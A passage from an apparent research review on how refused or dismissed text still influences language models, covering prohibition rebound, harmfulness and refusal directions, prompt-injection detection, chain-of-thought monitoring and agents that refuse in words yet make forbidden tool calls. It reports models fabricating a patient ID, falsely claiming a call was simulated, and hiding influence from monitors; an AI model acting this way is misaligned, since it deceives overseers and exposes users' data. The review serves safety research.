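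In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, forbidding a concept raised the similarity by 0.012 compared with adding nothing (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021). Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage. For example, models told not to mention self-harm wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead.

The last row of the table makes this interpretation doubtful. An instruction to avoid flowers brought the text closer to white bears than an instruction to avoid white bears did. The flower instruction is a better control than neutral text because it has the same form as the white bear instruction. Compared with this control, forbidding white bears lowered the similarity by 0.012. This negative influence is consistent with the stories in which Opus 4.6 steered away from its secret words.

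The rule for excluding runs complicates both comparisons. The study analyzed only 375 of 408 outputs under the direct prohibition. If the other 33 were excluded because they named the concept, the 0% in the table results from the exclusion, and the real rate was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% with no instruction. The study kept the control outputs that named the concept, which raised the controls' average similarity. The direction of the prohibition's effect is therefore uncertain, but in either direction it is about a tenth as large as the effect of requesting the concept.

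Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, do report a rebound. They gave nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, prompts containing a topic, an instruction not to mention a word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. With ℓ as the length of the filler, ranked from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest), the rebound is

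$$\Delta s(\ell)=\log_2 p(\text{forbidden}\mid \ell)-E\big[\log_2 p(\text{forbidden}\mid \ell\ge 0.95)\big]$$

A rebound value of 1 means that the word is twice as probable as it is after the longest filler. Rebound appeared immediately after the instruction and was strongest when the filler was related to the topic. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or even negative rebound.

This doesn't contradict the order that Ramnauth and Scassellati found, because the two studies compare different things. Mann and colleagues compare a recent prohibition with a distant one. If the boost that Niu and colleagues found for any word in the context fades with distance, a recent instruction to include the word would produce a "rebound" too. Mann and colleagues also compare prompts with and without the prohibition, but the prompts without it apparently omit the word as well. The rebound would resemble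 the human one only if the word were more probable after "do not mention" than after a neutral mention at the same distance.

Mann and colleagues have stronger evidence about the mechanism because they tested causation, which a probe doesn't do. They switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. Out of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that lowered the word's probability most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. Niu and colleagues also traced a distracting word's influence to a small set of heads, so both studies may have found parts of a general mechanism for repeating recent words.

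### Judging a request and declining it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later because chat software adds marker tokens after each user message.

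The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted and the harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So activations at the end of the request seem to reflect whether it is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt seem to reflect whether the model will refuse.

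At each position, the difference between the average activations of two groups gives a direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that these directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations can make the model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No".

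When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When asked the same question about a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the refusal direction represented danger, adding it should not make the model answer that the bomb request is harmless. The direction seems instead to promote words of refusal, whatever the question.

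This also makes the cake result less convincing than it looks, because "No" is both the model's original assessment and the word that the refusal direction promotes. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong summary of the work, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

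Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so declining a request need not erase the model's assessment that it is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) found separable harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, both in the prompt and in the reply, although some of the jailbreaks it examined worked by suppressing the harmfulness direction instead.

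Readings taken at a single token may be unreliable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the reading depended mainly on which token came last, so a difference in punctuation could look like a difference in harmfulness. This weakens claims that rest on the readings alone, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments in which adding a direction changed the answer.

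If the assessment and the refusal are separate, each might affect later turns separately. A model could keep responding more cautiously to a user because of what the request revealed, or keep declining because its last reply was a refusal. The models in Jordan's experiment may differ in which effect is stronger. This is speculation, since these experiments cover only the turn in which the request appears.

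### A claim withdrawn and restored

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, studied whether an internal change goes away once later text reverses its cause. They gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open model, 108 objectionable messages, each as a direct statement, as a question, and as the same question followed by an affirmative answer, which restores the original claim. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions, so restoring the claim brought back only about half of the lost refusals.

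The activations changed in a similar way. Asking instead of stating weakened a refusal-related signal in 99 of 105 further samples, and the affirmation recovered 63% of the drop. Similarly, Shnaidman found that later text only partly reversed the effect of false claims that the user took back. Here, though, the earlier text made the model less likely to refuse, and the model hadn't rejected any of it.

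To test whether the remaining difference matters, Xu and colleagues took 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. Write *z* for the activations at the last 21 token positions in layer 52 of 64. The remaining difference is

$$m=z(P)-z(QA)$$

They added *m* to the activations of *QA* without changing its text, and the model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. This shows that the difference can cause a refusal. The result is somewhat expected, though, because *z*(*QA*) + *m* equals *z*(*P*), so the edit replaces a large block of activations with the block from a prompt that the model had refused.

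In a narrower, more informative edit, Xu and colleagues split *m* into a part along the direction in which the activations move when a statement becomes a question, and a part perpendicular to it. Adding only the first part restored refusal in 11 of 13 cases, while adding the perpendicular part or random directions restored none. When they also removed the component that overlapped with the refusal-related signal, only one refusal returned. So in these cases, the affirmed question still carried some of the internal effect of having been a question. The cases were selected because they showed the mismatch, so the success rate doesn't apply to messages in general.

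In the same model, the difference between the three forms could be detected many layers before it had much effect on the reply. A simple classifier could tell the forms apart almost perfectly at every layer, including layer 1. But copying the statement's activations into the last two positions of the affirmed question had almost no effect on the first word of the reply until after layer 24, and reached its full effect only around layer 51.

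### Planted instructions

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced a way to detect planted instructions from activations. They recorded the activations at the last token twice, once after the model had read only the user's task and again after it had also read an external document. The difference is the *activation delta*:

$$\delta=\text{Act}(\text{task and document})-\text{Act}(\text{task})$$

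A linear probe on δ separated clean documents from those containing planted instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in six models, including for kinds of attack absent from its training data.

The researchers also had the models reply, and used GPT-4 to sort the replies by whether the model had obeyed the planted instruction, rejected it, or not reacted to it. A second, learned measure of how far the activations had moved gave similar values for all three groups. This is one of the few internal measurements for instructions that a model rejected. The researchers recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the rejection itself couldn't have affected them. The result shows that an instruction the model is about to reject shifts the activations about as much as one it is about to obey, so the size of the shift is little help in predicting how the model will respond.

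Telling a model beforehand to ignore instructions had more effect on the trace. When Mixtral 8x7B had to summarize old chat logs full of requests, the average movement was 1.15. With an emphatic warning not to follow anything in the logs, it fell to 0.54, about the same as for clean documents (0.55). The warning may keep the model from treating the requests as tasks at all. But Abdelnabi and colleagues are unsure what their signal captures and suggest it may partly reflect grammar or structure. In one test, a probe distinguished a direct instruction to answer a question from the same question worked naturally into the text, which fits either explanation.

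*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a signal of this kind affects what a model does. The prompts used the same command, such as calculating a sum, either as an instruction to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. A probe could read the command's role with an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama 3.1 8B, even when quotation marks indicated the opposite role from the one they had indicated in training. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508, close to chance.

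For the test of causation, they used 100 pairs of plain user requests, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They copied activations from the weather request into the calculator request at the last token before the model named a tool. Let *d* be the direction that separates instructions from notes, scaled to length 1. To copy only the part along *d*, they changed the calculator request's activations *h* using the weather request's activations *h*ᴰ:

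$$h'=h+d\,\big(d\cdot(h^{D}-h)\big)$$

The table shows how often each edit changed the chosen tool.

| Layer | All activations copied (%) | Only the part along *d* (%) | Everything except that part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 100 | 82 | 4 |
| 20 | 100 | 96 | 6 |
| 22 | 100 | 98 | 7 |

A probe could read the role before edits along *d* had any effect on the choice of tool, so being able to read a trace does not prove that the trace influences behavior.

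The failed edits don't prove an absence of influence either. At layers 8 to 16, even copying all the activations at that token changed nothing, although the model must already have been processing the request. Later layers can read the request again from its own tokens, which the edit didn't change. The successful edits switched the tool even though both requests in each pair were genuine user instructions and so had the same role. The direction *d* must therefore have carried information about the tool as well as the role. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe the result as sensitivity to an edit, not as evidence of how the model normally uses the direction.

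Separate tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while planted instructions try to redirect them. In its Slack tasks, editing Qwen's activations along *d*, the role signal that was easy to read in controlled prompts, left the attack success rate close to its original 34.6%. Editing along a different direction, calculated from runs in which the agent had obeyed an injection and runs in which it had resisted, lowered the rate to 21.2%. The results for Llama were nearly the same.

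The most direct evidence about resisted injections comes from swapping activations between runs. When Yu and colleagues copied layer-20 activations from runs in which the attack had worked into runs in which the agent had resisted, the attack succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% for control edits. Copying in the other direction lowered the success rate to 15.2% in the runs where the attack had worked. But the copied activations came from just before the agent acted and contained everything that differed between the runs, quite possibly including the decision itself. To find out whether a resisted instruction affects the user's own task, a researcher would have to copy activations from a run in which the instruction never appeared and check how the agent did that task.

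## Do reasoning traces show what refused text did?

A reasoning trace is ordinary text, so reading it doesn't require access to a model's internals, as reading activations does. Developers increasingly use a second model to check traces for signs of trouble, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. This might detect influence that isn't visible in a refusal, depending on whether the refused text shows up in the trace and whether the model really sets aside what it says it will.

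### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and real user conversations. Two judge models scored each reasoning trace and answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation), and the researchers averaged their scores. The paper calls a case a *leak* if the trace scores at least 4 on at least one principle while the answer scores below 4 on all of them. In one leak, the model worked through practical details of a violent request, then refused it and directed the user to emergency services.

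Leaks were rare. The rate ranged from 0.02% of prompts (about 8) for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 3.05% (about 1,250) for the small model DeepMath-Zero-7B. Ten of the 15 models had rates below 0.5%. In six models, the reverse case, an unsafe answer after a trace below the threshold, was more common than a leak.

These rates are shares of all prompts, including those that the model answered, and a leak can end in a safer substitute or a dubious answer that scores 3.5 instead of a refusal. The rates therefore don't measure how often a refusal follows unsafe reasoning.

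Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also found that harmful reasoning is rare. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and used an automated moderation tool to score each trace and answer. Most traces fell into the least harmful of five bands. When the reasoning was harmful, the answer tended to be more harmful too. The largest model has only 20 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading systems, although Kim and Kumar describe most of the four as frontier models.

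The figures in *Chain of Risk* support the same conclusion. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts from the same sources, three small models produced unsafe traces for 12% to 28% of prompts, while their leak rates in the main set were 0.8% to 1.6%. The two sets are only roughly comparable, but together they suggest that about one in twenty unsafe traces came before an answer below the threshold. For these models, an unsafe trace is usually followed by an unsafe answer, not a refusal.

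A prompt that gets past a model's defenses could produce both the harmful reasoning and the harmful answer, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. When Li and colleagues adjusted the activations of one of the small models to make it safer, unsafe traces fell from 237 to 54 of the 2,000, but unsafe answers fell only from 212 to 161. At least 107 of these 161 answers therefore followed a trace that scored below the threshold.

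Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to combine harmful reasoning with safe answers. They used a separate reward for each, so that the model would explore what a request might mean before deciding how to respond. It reliably gives a safe answer after exploring harmful possibilities, and it balances safety against needless refusals better than comparable open models. Because unsafe reasoning is a normal step before a refusal in this model, a monitor can't interpret an unsafe trace without some information about how the model was trained.

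### How the trace helps produce the refusal

A model may also discuss a request in its reasoning trace because it uses the trace to decide whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested this on four open models with 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five traces, then five answers from each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a model decides whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, scores for answers from the same trace should vary as much as scores for answers from different traces.

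| Model | Average spread of scores for the same request | Average spread for the same request and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

For all four models, the standard deviation was lower within a trace than across all answers, but some of this drop would occur even if the traces had no effect. Suppose one of the 25 answers to a request complies fully and the rest refuse. The standard deviation across all 25 is about 0.2, but the average within a trace is below 0.1 because four of the five traces lead only to refusals. Depending on how often such isolated answers occur, chance could explain much of the drop in the first three models, but it is unlikely to explain the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

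The results for individual requests are more convincing. One request was for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. GPT-OSS-20B complied almost fully in ten answers from each of two traces, and refused every time from the other three. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests that showed this kind of split, so these examples show that a trace can determine whether the model complies, but not that it usually does.

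To find where in the trace this happens, the researchers cut traces off after each sentence and let the model continue from there. The outcome settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but the first sentence often settled it in the DeepSeek model based on Llama, which learned by imitating a larger model's traces. Starting that model's reasoning with a chosen sentence could move the average score for a request from 0.00 to 0.98. The model usually refused after openings that described what someone else was asking for, and complied more often after openings in which it took up the task as its own, such as "I'm trying to figure out how". The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the other DeepSeek model.

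Because the researchers controlled the opening sentence, their result is good evidence that the trace helps cause the refusal, at least for requests near the boundary. Kim and Kumar suspect that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. That may be true of the many requests whose outcome was the same whatever the trace said, although Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could also reach the same decision during each trace. Either way, a developer who penalizes any mention of dangerous material in the trace may remove a step that some refusals depend on.

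None of these experiments includes a later turn. If software keeps the trace in the context, the request, the refusal and the trace may all influence the next reply. The trace discusses the request in more detail than the other two do.

### Cues that a model notices and dismisses

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether the traces of seven reasoning models reveal the influence of stray details. The models refused nothing, so this is evidence about irrelevant or disregarded text. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the traces and was told exactly which detail to look for. For the Claude models, it could read only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic's interface returns nothing more. The Claude traces in *Chain of Risk* are probably summaries too.

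In one of the four tasks, the models answered hard multiple-choice questions after reading worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. The monitor sorted each trace by whether the model used the pattern, noticed it without using it, or never mentioned it. Duzan and Stickland merge the first two groups when they report how answers changed, so their figures only compare traces that mention the pattern with traces that don't. Reporting the change for each group separately would have made this an ideal test of dismissed cues.

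With eight worked examples, 15% of answers moved to the suggested position. The models had mentioned the pattern in 18.7% of the traces behind those answers, and in 8.8% of the traces where the answer didn't move. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{moved}\mid\text{mentioned})\approx\frac{0.15\times0.187}{0.15\times0.187+0.85\times0.088}\approx0.27$$

The same calculation gives 0.14 for traces that never mention the pattern, so answers were roughly twice as likely to have moved when the trace mentioned it. This gap is mostly a difference between models. Grok 3 Mini wrote about 17 of the 20 traces in which the pattern was mentioned and the answer moved. When the other six models' answers moved, their traces almost never mentioned the pattern. Some answers would also have moved by chance.

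A rating task gives better evidence about dismissal. The models graded essays, job candidates, poems and medical cases from 1 to 10, with a stray detail added, such as that the poet was vegan. Duzan and Stickland counted a detail as influential only if it caused a statistically significant shift of at least half a point in the average of 20 ratings. The monitor detected 57% of these influences, but 25% when a system prompt told the models to judge the substance and set aside extraneous context. Much of the decline came from traces that discussed the detail and explicitly dismissed it, even though the ratings still shifted. The instruction reduced the number of influential details by only 14%. The paper doesn't report the size of the shift in the dismissed cases alone.

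Two other tasks separate the effect of such instructions on the choice from their effect on the trace. In one, the models chose between two everyday options, such as flights, after the user relayed a remark about one of them. In the other, they wrote code and chose a software library. The last column is the change rate multiplied by the share of changes that the monitor missed.

| Task and added instruction | Choices that changed (%) | Changes that the monitor detected (%) | Changed without detection (% of all runs) |
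|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice, no instruction | 42.7 | 16.2 | 36 |
| Everyday choice, focus on practical factors | 42.1 | 4.7 | 40 |
| Library, no instruction | 60.1 | 93.3 | 4 |
| Library, acknowledge the remark briefly and decide on technical merit | 48.5 | 68.9 | 15 |
| Library, treat such remarks as background noise | 31.2 | 57.0 | 13 |

For everyday choices, the instruction hid most of the visible influence but barely reduced the actual influence. For libraries, both instructions reduced the total influence but more than tripled the hidden part. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed library in 48.1% of runs when told to acknowledge the remark and move on, compared with 50.6% without the instruction. Detection, however, fell from 74.4% to 21.6%. In one trace, the model planned to briefly acknowledge the user's remark about a library's maintainers and then focus on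 technical merits, but it still switched to the rival library.

A changed choice that the monitor misses doesn't always mean the trace is false. The researchers kept only tasks where a model made the same choice in at least four of five runs, so some choices would have changed even without the remark. Some remarks were also relevant, such as one about a hidden fee, so a model was right to consider them. It's also hard to tell whether a model used a detail or dismissed it. A person's labels for 120 cases differed from the monitor's on 14, mostly where the model reasoned about the detail and then set it aside. Five versions of the monitor, using three judge models and three kinds of prompt, together caught only 27% of everyday influences, so the low detection rate isn't due to one poor monitor.

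Open commands were easier to detect. When the user told the model to choose a certain everyday option because of the remark and to keep the reason secret, the monitor detected 62% of the resulting choices, compared with 16% when the remark was a casual aside. Models often repeated the command in their reasoning despite being told to keep it secret. A planted instruction is also a command, so a monitor has a fair chance of seeing it in the trace. A side effect of the instruction, such as a lower opinion of the supplier whose email contained it, is more like the casual aside, whose influence the monitor usually missed.

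Traces are more informative when a model must reason through several steps to be influenced. Detection rose from 12% to 51% in a variant where the models could connect an everyday option to a damaging fact only by following a long chain of company ownership. A refused request may therefore leave a clearer record when its relevance to a later task takes several steps to work out than when it only changes the tone.

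### Asking the model what it relied on

Instead of interpreting a trace, a developer can ask for a direct statement. Zhou and colleagues had models end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". They checked that line against their removal test, which repeats the question without the information. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to crediting influential information and to not crediting the rest:

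$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{credited}\mid\text{influential})+P(\text{not credited}\mid\text{not influential})\big]$$

A model scores 0.50 if it always writes "none" or if it credits everything. The eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Most credited the suggestions too rarely, but GPT-5 mini credited 71% of those that had changed its answer and 65% of those that hadn't, for a score of 0.53. Accuracy also depended on where the information came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited an answer key in its system prompt in 92% of the cases where the key mattered, but a user's suggestion in only 8% of the cases where the suggestion mattered.

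Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, replacing only the final line with a correct one based on the removal test. This raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. In the main test, the model credited none of the influential suggestions before training. Afterwards, it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the suggestions that hadn't mattered. Training on shuffled labels left balanced accuracy at 0.50, so the model was learning more than a format. It also did better than chance (0.77) on answers that agreed with the suggestion, where agreement alone can't show whether the suggestion mattered.

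The skill transferred unevenly. After training on four kinds of information, the model improved on two kinds it hadn't seen, but barely on notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). Training on users' suggestions alone lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. The final version contradicted the draft in 26% of the responses where the model had drafted the line in its reasoning, compared with 2% before training. In those cases, a monitor reading the reasoning would have seen a different account from the one the user received.

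The removal test doesn't count cases where refused text pushes a model away from an answer. If a refused request makes a model avoid a subject, training on the test's labels would teach the model to report that the request had no influence. The training also teaches a model only to disclose influence and doesn't reduce it.

### What "I will ignore this" tells a monitor

In the invented supplier example, suppose the purchasing assistant writes "I will ignore this instruction" in every trace. It does ignore the command, but its recommendation still shifts by 12 points. A monitor that took the sentence to mean the recommendation was also unaffected would be wrong, and no single trace could reveal the error.

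The sentence does show that the model registered the text and classed it as something to set aside, which we couldn't tell from a trace that never mentioned the text. Writing the sentence probably also makes the model less likely to follow the command, because the wording of a trace can strongly affect whether the model refuses. The sentence is weaker evidence if the developer told the model to dismiss such text, because the model may then be following a template, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done with the remarks about libraries.

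The sentence doesn't show that the rest of the answer is what the model would have written without the text. A monitor can't settle this by comparing runs that contain the sentence with runs that don't, because how much the text affected the model may change how likely the model is to write the sentence. But a monitor can use the sentence to choose which runs to repeat with the text removed.

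## Can a model refuse in words and still make the tool call?

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, an agent can refuse in words and still do what the text asked. Its turn can contain both prose for the user and tool calls, and the software runs the calls regardless of the prose. A grader who reads only the prose records a refusal even if the model also carried out the request.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. A user asked it to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. The model replied that it could not, because this would violate the patient's privacy, but in the same turn it called the tool that retrieves patient records, with the option for protected health information switched on. The refusal was conditional, since the model also asked for the patient's ID and offered to retrieve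 the record once it had one. But the call already contained an ID, which the model had made up.

In another case, the model declined to open a privileged legal file, offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, and said it had only simulated the call, but the log contains a real call. The model may have meant the call as an illustration, but software can't distinguish an illustrative call from a real one if both have the same format.

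The researchers gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests each, from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three forms: without tools (as a chat message), with tools, and with tools plus pressure such as a claim of special authority. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was neutral for a third of the requests, contained safety reminders for another third, and encouraged tool use for the rest. A call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected data. The last three columns of the table cover only requests that the model had refused in chat.

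| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call with tools (%) | Unsafe call with tools and pressure (%) | Unsafe call with tools and safety reminders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 66 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 35 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 23 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

These rates come from separate runs, so they don't measure how often a single turn contains both a refusal and an unsafe call. The model may not have refused at all in the run with tools. The prompts in that run also include a request for a particular tool, and this difference in wording could account for some of the gap.

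### Two rates that are easy to confuse

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured how often models made a tool call and refused the request in the same turn. They gave a tool for fetching web pages to seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each of 296 requests asked the model to open a given page and use it for a harmful purpose. The models made 1,274 calls, and 33.6% of them came with a genuine refusal (95% interval 31.1 to 36.2). The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B, which made only 23 calls, to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

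This doesn't mean that a refusal has a one-in-three chance of hiding a call. The two rates count the same turns but divide by different totals:

$$P(\text{call}\mid\text{refusal})=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{call})\times\frac{\text{number of calls}}{\text{number of refusals}}$$

In an invented example, models make 500 harmful tool calls, and 168 of them (33.6%) come with a refusal. The share of refusals that come with a harmful call would be 42% if the models refused 400 times in all, but only 10.5% if they refused 1,600 times.

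Nawal and colleagues looked for refusals only in turns with a tool call, so their data don't give the total number of refusals, but they do give a minimum for the share that came with a call. About 428 calls came with a refusal, and about 798 turns contained no call. Even if every turn without a call was a refusal, about 35% of refusals came with a call. In about 232 of the turns without a call, the model gave a harmful answer. If those turns weren't refusals, the minimum rises to about 43%.

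*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often frontier models refuse in words but still make a forbidden tool call. The study tested six leading models from early 2026 as assistants in systems that held sensitive data, such as patient records or production passwords. Users asked for data that the assistant wasn't allowed to access, usually with a jailbreak. Fixed rules identified forbidden calls. The final message counted as a refusal if a pattern matcher found refusal wording in it and it contained no personal data.

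When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. With safety instructions in the system prompt, this rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. The share of forbidden calls that came with a refusal can be estimated from the published percentages. The table gives both rates for four of the models under the prompt that encouraged tool use.

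| Model | Refusals that came with a forbidden call (%) | Forbidden calls that came with a refusal (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3 | 33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 53.2 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.3 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.2 | 15 |

More than half of GLM-4.7's refusals came with a forbidden call, but over 90% of its forbidden calls came with no refusal. The middle column helps readers judge whether to trust a refusal, and the last column shows how many forbidden calls a search for refusals would wrongly mark as safe. Claude's figure in the middle column is low partly because it made no tool calls at all in 66% of these runs.

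### Refusing after the call

In many of the counted cases, the model may have made the tool call before it refused, although the patient-record case looks like a refusal followed by a call. Nawal and colleagues describe their models as refusing after issuing the call. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which came after all the calls, so they counted a model that looked up the data and then declined to share it the same as one that claimed to refuse while acting.

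They consider this explanation unlikely where the model made a single forbidden call and stopped, as it did in 167 of the 219 cases that occurred despite safety instructions. But we would expect a model that looked first and then declined to make a single call followed by a refusal. In a third of their runs, software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. If the model repeated this denial in its final message, the message could match the pattern for a refusal even though the model itself had not declined anything.

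How much it matters that a model calls a tool before refusing depends on the tool. Opening a web page before deciding whether to help can be reasonable, but a refusal after a payment or a deletion is too late to prevent it. Even when a call only reads data, such as a patient's record, the data stays in the context after the model declines to show it and can influence later turns like any other text.

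In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models clearly harmful workplace requests in five languages, along with tools that could reject job candidates, delete files or transfer money. The models made a substantive tool call in 16,822 cases. In 1,441 of these (8.57%), a judge model found a harmful call together with a refusal or an ethical objection. When the researchers replayed those 1,441 in a simulated company, 69% changed something in it.

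This category includes more than refusals. In one case, Qwen3-14B called the payment tool to bribe an inspector, confirmed the transaction, and then warned that bribery is prohibited. A human rater agreed with the judge on only 14 of 21 such cases. Rates also vary widely between models, and two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, account for about half of the 1,441 cases.

The share of tool calls that come with a refusal can rise while behavior becomes safer. Adding ethical instructions to the system prompt lowered the rate of harmful actions from 13.6% to 2.8% of all trials. But for requests in Mandarin, the share of substantive calls that came with a refusal or objection rose from 10% to 40%. Most of the Mandarin cases under the ethical instructions came from Llama 3.1 8B.

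### Why the words and the call come apart

Some of the contradiction may come from the developer's instructions. In *Mind the GAP*, the prompt that encouraged tool use included an instruction to "Always call the relevant tools first" and respond afterwards. A model that follows this literally will make the call before it refuses. But the instruction can't explain every case, because GPT-5.2 combined a refusal with a forbidden call in 21% of all runs under a neutral prompt, compared with 28% under the encouraging one.

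The mere presence of tools also affects whether a model refuses. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, moving from chat to tool use in steps. In plain chat, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests. With a system prompt that described it as an autonomous agent but gave it no tools, it refused 96%. When the tools were visible but the user asked for an answer in prose, it refused 40%, and when the user asked it to use the tools, it refused 10%.

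All eight models refused less when they had tools available, by 9 to 55 percentage points. Part of this drop came from a system prompt instruction to issue tool calls. Without that instruction, the drop was 6 to 39 points. In the runs with tools, the researchers checked only whether the model called the function that the harmful task needed. A turn with both a refusal and the call therefore counted as compliance, and the results don't show how many such turns there were.

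*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports that two models followed every rule in a text-only test of financial transactions but broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases once they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that this design can't separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to use it.

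A deeper explanation is that safety training mostly rewards good text. Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models choose tool calls through a partly separate process, which this training affects less. GPT-5.2, for example, sometimes masked sensitive values such as social security numbers in its message to the user while putting the real values into the tool call. The hypothesis can't be confirmed from behavior alone, because behavior doesn't reveal the internal mechanism.

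Activations provide some evidence that models with tools still detect harm, but that it takes more harm to make them refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues found that a harmfulness direction derived from chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But when requests scored the same on a shared measure of harmfulness, the models refused less often with tools than in chat, especially at low scores. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

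Gupta and colleagues found that a refusal-related signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level stopped 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model made no call at all. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe, so the signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. It is also a questionable measure of refusal, because removing it made two of the models refuse more often in chat.

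The same line of reasoning may produce both the objection and the call. In one Claude trace from *Mind the GAP*, the model identified the request as a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four production credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. A keyword classifier flagged a similar pattern, recognizing the risk and then going ahead, in 222 of 254 Claude runs with a forbidden call. The classifier is crude, but if it is roughly right, the model made many of these calls because it relied on another system to stop it.

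### Training on written refusals

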